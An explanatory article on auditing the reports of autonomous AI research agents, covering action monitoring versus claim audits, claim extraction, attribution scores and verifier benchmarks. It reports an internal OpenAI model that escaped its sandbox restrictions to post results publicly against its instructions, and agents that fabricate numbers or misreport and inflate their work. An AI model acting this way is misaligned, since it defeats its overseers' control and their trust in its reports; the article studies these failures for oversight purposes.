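# Auditing the claims of autonomous research agents

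## What is the difference between auditing actions and auditing claims?

Autonomous research agents are AI systems that carry out many steps of a research project by themselves and write up the result. Most current ones combine a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with tools such as a search engine and a programming environment. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) include any system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, which excludes models that a person prompts at every turn.

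There are two main kinds of research agent. Deep research agents search for sources, read them and write a cited report, usually without running experiments. Other agents also run experiments by writing code, training models or analysing data, and then produce something that looks like a scientific paper. In both cases, the report is the final text, and the research record is everything used or produced along the way, including action logs, code, data, raw outputs and abandoned attempts.

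An overseer can audit what a research agent did, or whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it gives, and an agent can pass one audit and fail the other. Some research machines that predate language models were easier to check. Ding and colleagues point to Adam, a "robot scientist" of 2009 that discovered new scientific knowledge by itself. The research line that produced Adam logged hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so a reader could trace each claim. Agents built on language models write fluent prose, and readers often can't trace a sentence back to its evidence.

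### How a research agent works, and what each stage leaves behind

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of steps that most research agents share, whatever their design. The agent first plans by breaking a broad goal into smaller tasks. An auditor can later recover the goal as the user stated it, the plan, and any constraints, such as which settings the experiment should cover.

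During execution, the agent runs its tools. It sends search queries, opens papers, writes code, reads the error messages and tries again. This stage produces most of the research record, which can be very long. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 runs by research agents and counted a median of 185 tool calls per run, with 2,816 in the longest.

In the writing stage, the agent turns this material into a report, which gives the auditor sentences, numbers and citations to check. Many systems then add a review stage, in which a second model comments on the draft or scores it. Rasheed and colleagues doubt that this review catches much. The reviewing model often works from the same evidence as the writing model, so it can detect inconsistencies within the draft but is unlikely to detect that the experiment tested the wrong thing.

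The company that runs an agent can keep all of this, but an outsider usually gets less. Ding and colleagues looked at what developers had released for 24 working systems. They found code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds or execution traces, which a reader needs to reproduce a run, for only 38%. The percentages are rough because there were so few systems, but an outside auditor should expect to have the report and perhaps the code, but not a record of how the agent got from the code to the report.

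### Two questions about the same run

Action oversight means checking each step an agent took to judge whether it was forbidden, harmful or faulty. The overseer needs the log of actions, preferably with the model's reasoning, and needs to know what the user permitted, which files were off limits and where results could go. The overseer may judge a single step or a chain of steps, and the verdict often takes effect immediately, because an overseer who is watching live can block the action or pause the session.

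OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of one such system, which the company uses on its internal agents: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's earlier *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that judging actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a model that works for days can combine steps that each look acceptable into an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor therefore now follows the whole trajectory.

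A claim audit starts from the agent's report rather than its actions. The auditor separates the report into claims (single statements that a reader can check individually) and judges whether a careful reader of the evidence would accept each one as stated. The evidence is whatever the claim rests on, which might be a passage in a cited paper, a table of results or a script. The agent's behaviour affects the verdict on a claim only where it changes the value of the evidence.

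*Clarus* (2026), a design for networks of cooperating research agents, includes a simple audit that compares each result with what the agent declared it would deliver and with the evidence for it. Fixed rules first check that the code ran, the output is not empty and the references to evidence are complete. A language model then judges whether the output has real content and fits the goal. The design does not rely on an agent's own account of its work, or on the finished product alone, because an output can look complete but lack evidence or miss the task.

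Rasheed and colleagues argue that even a sufficiently detailed log would not make the claim audit unnecessary. A log can show that an agent retrieved a paper and later wrote a sentence citing it, but not whether the paper supports the sentence. Existing provenance standards have the same limitation, since they record how a system produced an output but not why anyone should believe it. Running the agent again does not help much either, because the model may behave differently the second time.

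Action oversight and claim audits overlap in the material they examine. The auditing system of Siow and colleagues reads an agent's full log and checks plans, experiments, claims and the use of sources in a single pass. It sorts its findings into 14 types of "research integrity violation", which range from idea generation to paper writing and include both faulty actions and faulty claims. The two kinds of oversight therefore differ mainly in whether they judge actions or claims, and much less in the documents they use.

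### Good conduct and good conclusions come apart

Since the two verdicts are about different things, there are four possible combinations.

| | Evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence does not support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable actions** | Sound research | Permitted steps, wrong or overstated conclusion |
| **Unacceptable actions** | Valid finding, reached or released in a forbidden way | Broken rules and a conclusion that fails as well |

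An internal OpenAI model produced a valid finding but broke its instructions while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a network makes during training), which brought a significant improvement. Other participants adopted the schedule, and six later record submissions cite it. But the model had been told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The contest's rules asked for a public submission on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox restrictions to make one. An audit of the submission's claims would have found nothing wrong, so only an audit of the model's actions could have caught the violation.

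An agent can also fail both checks at once. If it tunes its method on test files it was told to leave alone, then reports the score as performance on unseen data, it has broken a rule and made a claim the score doesn't support. The full record can reveal this, but the report alone would not.

Action oversight is weakest when every step is allowed but the conclusion still does not hold, as happened in one early system.

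### The AI Scientist's efficiency paper

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, an agent meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to research "green" recommender systems, which suggest films or products while using less energy. They gave it two starting ideas and a small working program that predicts film ratings. The program measured its accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance between a predicted and an actual rating, where lower is better.

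The agent added ten ideas of its own. It used a coding assistant to change the program for each idea, got seven of the twelve experiments to run, and wrote seven manuscripts. In one, it claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a better RMSE and a drop in training time from 116 seconds to 115, but memory use had gone up.

An overseer watching the actions would have seen an agent edit a program that its users had given it to edit, run the program, and write a paper, and would have found nothing to block. An auditor who starts from the claim would quickly have to judge it unsupported. The claim is about energy, so the better RMSE, which measures accuracy, does not bear on it. The saved second is less than 1% of the training time, and the manuscript did not discuss whether such a difference was statistically or practically significant. The extra memory counts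 against the claim, and the manuscript did not address that either. The same numbers would have supported a more modest claim that accuracy improved in this run at nearly the same training time and with more memory.

In The AI Scientist's review stage, the reviewing model recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but according to Beel and colleagues, it identified none of the truly serious problems that they had found themselves. It often complained that the research used a single small dataset, which was the evaluators' choice and not the agent's.

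One retelling of the case also contains an error. Rasheed and colleagues, who use the case as a central example, report increases of 23% in computing operations and 18% in wall-clock time. Neither figure appears in the paper by Beel and colleagues, which reports a slight decrease in training time. The figures may come from another source, but a claim audit should catch this kind of mismatch, whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

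Beel and colleagues tested an old system, the AI Scientist, running on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Beel (2026) notes that Sakana released an improved second version in 2025. The case shows how a conclusion can fail even when the conduct is fine, but not how often that happens now. Siow and colleagues provide more current data, from agents running on much newer and more capable models. The two most frequent types of violation in those runs were misreporting the work done and inflating the contribution. Together they made up 57.6% of everything the auditing system found, so most of the detected problems were still in the write-up.

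### Error, fabrication and motivated reasoning

An unsupported claim can come about in several ways, and the seven manuscripts contain examples of more than one.

Plain error is the easiest to recognise. In one experiment, an agent tested e-fold cross-validation, an energy-saving variant of a standard procedure for testing a model on different portions of the data. The agent planned to set the number of portions, *e*, to 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code held *e* at 2 throughout, and it did not re-run the standard procedure for comparison. As a result, the variant appeared to perform better than the standard procedure, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the variant can only save energy.

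Fabrication means that a datum, method, result or reference in the report does not match what exists or what the agent did. Four of the seven manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, with discrepancies in settings and performance figures. In everyday use the word implies an intent to deceive, but it does not when applied to research agents. A number that doesn't match is a fabrication even if the model produced it because a number belonged at that point in the sentence.

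Motivated reasoning is selecting or interpreting evidence to reach a conclusion favoured in advance. The efficiency paper looks like an instance, since the project set out to save energy and the write-up reported a saving. But the agent may instead have lost sight of the original goal, or simply written the kind of sentence that usually ends such papers. Rasheed and colleagues suspect that the incentives are at fault, because developers tend to reward agents for completing a coherent manuscript and not for noticing that the results contradict the aim. They also argue that the logs cannot settle which explanation is right, because logs record which code ran and what it output, but not why the agent read the outcome as a success.

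A claim audit doesn't need to establish what the agent intended. Its verdict depends on the claim and the evidence, so the sentence about energy efficiency fails whether it came from a bug, a fabrication or a preference. In the method of Siow and colleagues, each finding likewise consists of a description of the behaviour, a violation type and the log passages that prove it, with no entry for intent. This is a practical advantage because a language model's intentions are so hard to establish. Intent is harder to ignore when overseeing actions, since an overseer who must decide whether to let an agent continue has good reason to care what it is trying to do. OpenAI moved to monitoring whole trajectories partly because single actions reveal too little about intent.

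An auditor who sets intent aside and judges each claim separately may miss a bias across the claims. Honest mistakes should err in both directions, while motivated ones tend to favor the hoped-for result. Even a biased report can pass on every claim, since an agent that tries ten analyses and reports the most flattering one may describe that one accurately.

### How to score an auditor

Human and language-model auditors both make mistakes, and studies of their reliability use four standard measures. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, and that an auditor flags 120 claims as unsupported.

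| | Claim is unsupported | Claim is supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor flags it** | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| **Auditor passes it** | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the auditor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. An auditor can raise either one at the expense of the other: flagging everything gives perfect recall and terrible precision. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

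F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it comes to 73%. The false-positive rate is the share of supported claims that the auditor flags by mistake, here 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

A third of the flags in the example are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 4.4%, because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones. The effect grows as reports get better. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, an auditor with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 44 others, so its precision would fall to about 15%. A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of unsupported claims in the test set. Precision and recall also depend on which outcome a study counts as "positive". In the table it is an unsupported claim, but some researchers count supported claims instead, so their figures measure how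 well an auditor identifies supported claims.

Siow and colleagues had 17 AI researchers mark the violations in 60 agent runs, then compared their auditing system's findings with those marks. The system reached a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 83.3%, for an F1 of 85.2%. When a match also required the same violation type, F1 fell by 12.7 points, so the system was better at detecting violations than at classifying them. Siow and colleagues give no false-positive rate for individual violations, and it is hard to see how they could, because there is no definite list of the violations that could have occurred in a log of several hundred steps but did not. A report is easier to audit in this respect because an auditor can divide it into a definite number of claims and count those that pass as well as those that fail.

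## When is a claim supported, and how is support measured?

Dividing a report into claims takes judgement, and a poor division can change the verdicts. The auditor, usually a language model, goes through the text sentence by sentence, drops what can't be checked, and rewrites the rest as short statements. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for checking answers about scientific papers, asks for declarative sentences that each make one factual assertion, keep the original meaning and make sense on their own. The extraction instructions in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) also ask for a list of the web pages cited for each claim. If a claim has no citation, its list is left empty, so uncited claims are still counted.

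### Splitting sentences without losing their meaning

A sentence may cite one paper for the claim that a program is 95% accurate and a second paper for the claim that another program runs in 10 milliseconds. Each paper needs to support only the claim it is cited for. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in manuscripts, therefore assigns each citation only the words it is meant to support, plus any neighbouring sentences that rest on the same source. *FactReview* (2026), an automated peer reviewer, splits a statement when its parts need different evidence and keeps the conditions that limit its scope.

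Splitting a claim into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. An auditor could split this into one claim per state, or keep going until one of the claims is "California exists". Since finer splitting doesn't reliably improve fact-checking, they judge a set of claims by three other properties. The claims should follow from the original text (entailment) and capture everything checkable in it and nothing else (coverage), and each claim should include enough context for a checker to reach the right verdict (decontextualization).

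Lost context is hard to spot in advance. In one of their examples, a sentence describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own. But a checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence is true.

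Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes a claim's verdict. They rewrote extracted claims to include as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. They tested four extraction methods on answers written by Microsoft Copilot. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and search engine, because of either the missing context itself or the different evidence it led to.

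The methods also traded accuracy against completeness. VeriScore's claims followed from the text 99.2% of the time but captured only 56.1% of its checkable details. DnD captured 92.2% of the details, but about 11% of its claims did not follow from the text. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, did well on both measures (99.0% and 87.6%), partly because it sets aside sentences whose meaning it cannot determine. All four methods ran on GPT-4o, so newer models may do better. Missed details are a particular problem for an audit, because it cannot catch an error in a detail that was never extracted as a claim.

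Splitting a claim can also hide how its parts fit together. Suppose a report claims that a company's Berlin office cut its emissions by 30% in 2024. One document confirms that the Berlin office cut emissions, another gives a 30% cut for the Paris office, and a third describes cuts in 2024. Every part has some support, but no document supports the claim. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork aggregation in *The Warrant Gap* (2026).

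To test the effect of splitting claims, one study had small open models check them in parts: who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, this lowered one model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when the model compared the passages it had found with the full claim before giving its verdict. An auditor can therefore split a claim to find evidence, but should judge that evidence against the whole claim.

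### "According to the source"

The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as support. Much of today's measurement derives from a definition that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) wrote for chatbots and summarisers in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under this definition, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source with it and a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]".

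In their main example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot answers that he was 25. An encyclopedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The reader first restates the answer so that it stands alone: Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. "According to this paragraph" then fits in front of it, after a little arithmetic. The full definition thus has four conditions:

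1. The system supplies specific parts of some body of sources.
2. The statement has a clear meaning in its context.
3. A reader can restate it as a declarative sentence that needs no context except the date.
4. A generic reader, with a chosen level of confidence, accepts the restated sentence as being "according to" those parts.

Rashkin and colleagues tested the definition with human annotators in two steps. In the first, the annotators judged whether a statement was clear without seeing its source, because annotators who could see the source tended to use it to make sense of a vague statement. In the second, they saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the statement. A statement failed if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail.

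The definition doesn't specify how much background knowledge the reader may use. Rashkin and colleagues mention a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy. In a technical report, an expert will accept some steps that a lay reader would not, so two honest auditors can disagree about whether a source supports a claim even when they agree on what the source contains.

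### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned the same idea into scores that a program can compute. Its benchmark, ALCE, treats each sentence of an answer as one statement and uses a natural language inference model to test whether the statement follows from the passages it cites.

Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support. A statement scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, read together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a supported statement. A citation scores 0 if its statement has no full support, or if the citation is superfluous, meaning that both of these conditions hold:

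1. The cited passage does not support the statement by itself.
2. The statement's other citations still support it after the auditor removes this one.

Unlike an auditor's precision and recall, citation recall and citation precision score the report itself.

Suppose a report states that a bridge opened in 1932 and is 500 metres long, and cites two passages. If one passage gives the year and the other gives the length, both citations count because the statement needs both for support. If each passage gives both facts, both citations still count. Gao and colleagues allow this redundancy because people often cite several sources to make an important claim more credible. If the first passage gives both facts and the second describes a different bridge, the second citation does not count.

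The test goes wrong when the second passage is about the right bridge but gives only the year. This passage scores 0, just like the passage about the wrong bridge, because it cannot support the whole statement and the first passage can support it alone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test overlooks partial support. Splitting the sentence into two claims first would solve the problem here, but could lose context.

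ALCE also had an easier task than an auditor of research agents, because its answers cited 100-word passages. An agent may cite a whole paper, so the auditor must find the relevant passage before judging whether it supports the claim. Many current audits use a general-purpose language model as the judge, and the model's errors affect every score.

### Different claims need different evidence

ALCE compares text with text, but an agent that runs experiments also makes claims about numbers and code. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for these agents' reports called Chain-of-Evidence. It requires a recorded chain linking every claim to evidence outside the report, and the kind of evidence depends on the kind of claim.

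| Claim type | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier study showed X | The study exists in a scholarly database, and its content fits the description |
| Numerical | The method scores 87.3% on a benchmark | A recorded output with that value, such as an execution log, measurement or simulation result |
| Methodological | The model is a three-layer network | The code that implements it |
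| Conclusion | The method beats the baseline by 5% | Supporting numerical or methodological claims, and verifiable reasoning from them |

The list leaves out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, which Meng and colleagues consider too dependent on expert judgement to check automatically.

For numerical claims, finding the right record can be harder than judging it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) applies the idea of attribution to numbers in agent-written papers. It deals with thousands of machine-written result entries, many of which contain the same value for different quantities. An auditor who finds 87.3 somewhere in the logs still has to show that it is the accuracy for the method and benchmark named in the claim.

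Any error in the claims beneath a conclusion carries over to it, and a conclusion can also add errors of its own, as in The AI Scientist's energy-efficiency paper. Meng and colleagues audit finished papers by re-running the code to check the reported score, looking for code that breaks the task's rules (which is close to action oversight), checking references, and comparing the described method with the code. For each reference, they check that the cited work exists and matches its bibliography entry, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. None of the four checks directly tests the paper's conclusions, so a paper could pass them all and still draw a conclusion that its results don't support.

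### Four measures for a whole report

Rasheed and colleagues propose a set of measures, the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, that describe how well an outsider can check a report as a whole. They picture the report as a network in which links run from sources, through steps of reasoning, to claims. Each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". Three of the measures are fractions and the fourth is a time:

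- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
- Provenance soundness = citations whose source entails the claim / all citations
- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between its sources
- Audit effort = average minutes a domain expert needs to verify one claim

To measure soundness, a model gives each pair of claim and source an entailment score between 0 and 1, and the pair counts as sound if its score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field. Audit effort is the effort an expert needs to check a claim, given its path through the network and the cited sources. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them.

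The measures can give different results for the same report. For example, a hypothetical report on white roofs makes ten claims, each citing one specific passage in a real document.

| | Claim in the report | Content of the cited passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first trial covered 40 homes | The same number | Yes |
| 2 | Indoor temperatures in those homes fell by 2 °C | The same figure | Yes |
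| 3 | The second trial lasted two summers | The same duration | Yes |
| 4 | The coating costs $9 a litre | A price list with $9, a misprint for $19 | Yes |
| 5 | White roofs cut household electricity use by 15% | A 15% cut in air-conditioned homes only | No |
| 6 | The cooling effect lasts ten years | Measurements over two years | No |
| 7 | White roofs cool homes more than insulation does | A comparison with planted roofs | No |
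| 8 | Residents sleep better | Bedroom temperatures, but no data on sleep | No |
| 9 | White roofs do not raise heating bills | Higher heating bills in a cold city | No |
| 10 | White roofs are the cheapest way to cool any home | A general introduction to white roofs | No |

Provenance coverage is 100% (10/10) because a reader can trace every claim to a passage. Provenance soundness is 40% (4/10). If the sources also disagree on two points, the heating bills and the life of the coating, and the report mentions neither disagreement, contradiction transparency is 0% (0/2). If an expert needs 2 minutes to check each supported claim and 7 to check each of the others, audit effort is (4 × 2 + 6 × 7) / 10 = 5 minutes per claim. If each claim is one sentence, citation recall and citation precision are also both 40%.

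A reader who only checks that the links work would find nothing wrong with this report. Soundness alone would be easy to inflate. If the agent deleted the six bad citations and kept the claims, soundness would rise to 100% while coverage fell to 40%. If it deleted the six claims as well, both would be 100%, but most of what the reader wanted to know would be gone. Dey and Collomosse found a similar problem with their own measure, the share of "supported" verdicts that the cited text justifies. They always report accuracy next to it because a fact-checker can raise the share by rarely calling anything supported.

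Contradiction transparency has a loophole too, because it counts only conflicts among the sources an agent retrieved. An agent that searches only for studies favouring white roofs has no conflicts to disclose, so the measure becomes 0/0.

### Which of these have been measured

Rasheed and colleagues calculated coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency only for a constructed example with three claims and four sources. In it, an agent that hides its reasoning has a coverage of 0.33, a soundness of 0.25 and a transparency of 0, while one that records its reasoning scores 1.0 on all three. They explain the soundness of 0.25 inconsistently, as one valid citation out of four in the caption but as one claim out of four with a traceable path in the main text. The second explanation would be coverage, and the example has only three claims.

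Researchers have applied measures similar to coverage and soundness to working systems. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the answers of data-analysis agents into claims and calculates a "grounding rate", the share of claims whose support an auditor can recover from the evidence the agent exposes. This rate combines coverage with soundness because a claim needs both a trail and actual support to count. The paper's own agent, which builds a network of data, calculations and claims as it works, scored 87.61%. The other agents, which leave an ordinary log of code and text, scored between about 60% and 79%. Meng and colleagues define a narrower measure similar to coverage, the share of numerical claims that match an entry in the experimental log, but could apply it only to their own agent because the others did not link claims to log entries.

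Contradiction transparency and audit effort, as Rasheed and colleagues define them, remain proposals. Calculating contradiction transparency requires finding every real conflict among the sources, including those the agent missed. Measuring audit effort requires timing experts as they check claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute, but one step in a difficult proof can take longer to check than ten simple look-ups.

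### Stronger and weaker checks

All of these measures count checks, but some checks are stronger than others. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | Where it is typical |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests | Coding agents |
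| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories |
| IV | Grounding in a source | Deep research |
| V | Proxy or learned reward | Research loops that run without outside validation |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Human–AI collaboration |
| VII | Agreement between agents, or logs | Systems of several agents |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Language models as judges |

Grounding in a source ranks below re-execution because a source check establishes only that the evidence exists and appears to back the claim. Ding and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic agent that points to a genuine opacity in a chest X-ray but draws the wrong diagnosis from it. With re-execution, if an agent reports a score of 87.3%, an auditor can run the code again and see whether it produces that number. The result does not depend on the opinion of the model that wrote the report.

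Re-execution also has limits. A correct number can come from a wrong mechanism, and an equation that predicts new data well may not be the true physical law. Many claims also cannot be executed, such as the statement that an earlier study found an effect. For these claims, grounding may be the best check available, but in practice it is often weaker than its rank suggests. A language model usually decides whether the source supports the claim, so a rank IV check depends on a rank VIII check.

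The lower half of the ranking is debatable. Ding and colleagues place learned rewards above human experts, although they say that an agent can game learned rewards. Their order favours checks that run automatically, but an expert who spends an hour on one surprising conclusion may well catch more errors than a reward model would.

The ranking applies to single claims, since one report usually contains claims of several kinds. In theorem proving, a proof checker can guarantee that a proof is valid, but the check that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture is much weaker. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make readers trust the others more. In an experimental paper, an auditor may be able to re-run the code behind the scores and look up the references, but the interpretation often rests on judgement alone.

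### Supported does not mean true

Claim 4 in the white-roof report gives the wrong price for the coating, which costs $19, but it passes the audit because it repeats a misprint in its source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are true, and left the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. A true claim can also be unsupported. Residents under white roofs may sleep better, even though the passage cited for claim 8 contains no data on sleep.

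*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research, measures the two properties separately. It gives agents 230 financial tasks based on real requests, then audits the claims in their answers in two stages. The first stage checks whether the agent's log supports each claim. Retrieved text, tool outputs and calculations count as evidence, but the agent's own reasoning does not. This test is broader than a citation check because it also counts evidence that appears in the log but not in the answer. In the second stage, the auditor looks for further evidence where the log is insufficient or contradictory, and marks the claim as verified, refuted or unverified. A claim counts as refuted only if evidence explicitly conflicts with it.

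In the benchmark, a claim counts as "hallucinated" only if it has no support in the log and other evidence refutes it. Between 43% and 91% of the claims without support in the log were true, depending on the agent, presumably because the models had learned many of these facts in training. An auditor who treated every such claim as false would therefore be wrong most of the time for some agents. The software around the model accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the share of true but unsupported claims, compared with 8.8% for the model itself, so a low support score may partly reflect how an agent gathers and records its evidence.

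Results from Jin and colleagues also show that support and correctness can differ. Their agent and one built on Claude 4.5 Opus had similar overall task scores, 73.68 and 73.22, but their grounding rates were 87.61% and 73.57%. Even a complete trail doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Their software lets an agent attach a claim only to a value that exists in its calculations, but the agent can still describe that value misleadingly. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026), which proposes similar networks of claims and evidence, also warns that the links can be wrong.

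A full audit therefore has to record both whether each claim is supported and whether it is true. Readers still have to find the evidence for a true claim that is unsupported, and when a supported claim is false, the source needs correcting as well as the report. In *CompareDR*, a benchmark for comparing research reports (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor opens the cited pages first and searches further only if needed. In *AgenticFinBench*, if an agent repeats a wrong figure from a tool, the claim keeps its "grounded" label, but the error can still lower the answer's quality score.

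## How reliable are the judges that check claims against sources?

A judge receives a claim and some source text and returns a verdict, usually that the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives typical instructions for a language model in this role. The model may use only the supplied sentences and must watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately".

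Many audits merge "contradicted" and "not found" into one verdict, "unsupported". *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The judge assesses relevance and factual support separately. The page passes on relevance because it is about Taylor series, but the claim fails on factual support because the page defines the series as an infinite sum.

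Some judges are small models trained only to check claims against sources. They usually produce a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Other judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions.

### Small trained verifiers and large prompted models

The standard small verifier is *MiniCheck* (2024), whose best original version has 770 million parameters. Its developers built training examples with subtle errors. They split a human-written claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences, which supported the claim. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that usually did not support it. A second method removed sentences from real documents. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from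 an existing entailment dataset.

The model MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing earns 50%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

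Small verifiers have kept up with larger models on this test. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, scored 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for a larger MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Verifiers do worse on unfamiliar or more complex material. ThinknCheck fell to 64.7% on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a whole manuscript supports a peer reviewer's statement about it, with four possible verdicts. The best prompted models had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) between 0.45 and 0.50 on the main test sets, and entailment models never exceeded 0.24.

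*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier comparisons had also underrated prompted models by giving them instructions without examples. With nine worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 reached a macro-F1 of 88.7, compared with 81.2 for the larger version of MiniCheck.

More expensive prompted models are not reliably better judges. Leung and colleagues tested eight models from three companies on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but F1 scores for factual support ranged only from 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals all overlapped. A cheap judge therefore seems adequate for comparing a claim with one page, but the small trained verifiers are risky for whole papers or claims that take several steps to check.

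### What the benchmarks test

Several well-known attribution benchmarks set quite different tasks. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets into one yes-or-no test. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings of citation quality. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that finds the missing citation in a passage from a scientific paper. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models locate claims and their evidence in full papers.

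| Benchmark | Task | Size | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributionBench (Li and colleagues) | Does the evidence support the claim? | 3,296 test items | Yes or no | Macro-F1 of about 80% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
| CiteBench (Xu and colleagues) | How good are the citations? | 1,200 answers | Rating from 1 to 5 | Correlation of 0.73 with human ratings |
| CiteME (used by Choi and colleagues) | Which paper is missing here? | 130 excerpts | One correct paper | 68.1%; humans 69.2% |
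| CLAIM-BENCH (Javaji and colleagues) | Where are the claims and their evidence? | 100 papers, over 300 pairs | Marked passages | F1 of 0.59 for claims, 0.47 for evidence |
| ClearFacts (Seo and colleagues) | Does the document support the statement? | 1,590 items | Yes or no | Macro-F1 of 88.7 for o1 |
| Deep-Research Citation Benchmark (Leung and colleagues) | Does the cited page support the claim? | 624 pairs | Yes or no | F1 of 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6 |

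The AttributionBench score is out of date because it describes models from 2023. The near-human result on CiteME is for finding a suitable paper, which is a different task from judging a citation. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge correct citations, it accepted only 16% to 17% of them from the papers' abstracts and 36% to 38% from the full text. It accepted no wrong citations in either test, so this judge was far too strict.

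Xu and colleagues question whether support is the right thing to measure. In their example, an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction film script that supports the statement, but a physics book among the search results would have been a better source. An answer may also contain sentences that need no citation, such as one that repeats the user's question. A standard entailment score correlated at only 0.41 with the human ratings, while their own measure, which accounts for source quality and whether a sentence needs a citation, reached 0.73.

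### Which tests are nearly solved

Judges do best, and have little room left to improve, when the evidence is short or a reference answer is available. In *DocScope* (2026), several current models judged whether answers about long documents were correct, and each matched the human verdict more than 96% of the time. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on 98.4% of verdicts about claims in time-series analyses. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which paired clinical claims with verbatim quotes, the judge agreed with the two annotators on 91% and 89% of 70 pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%.

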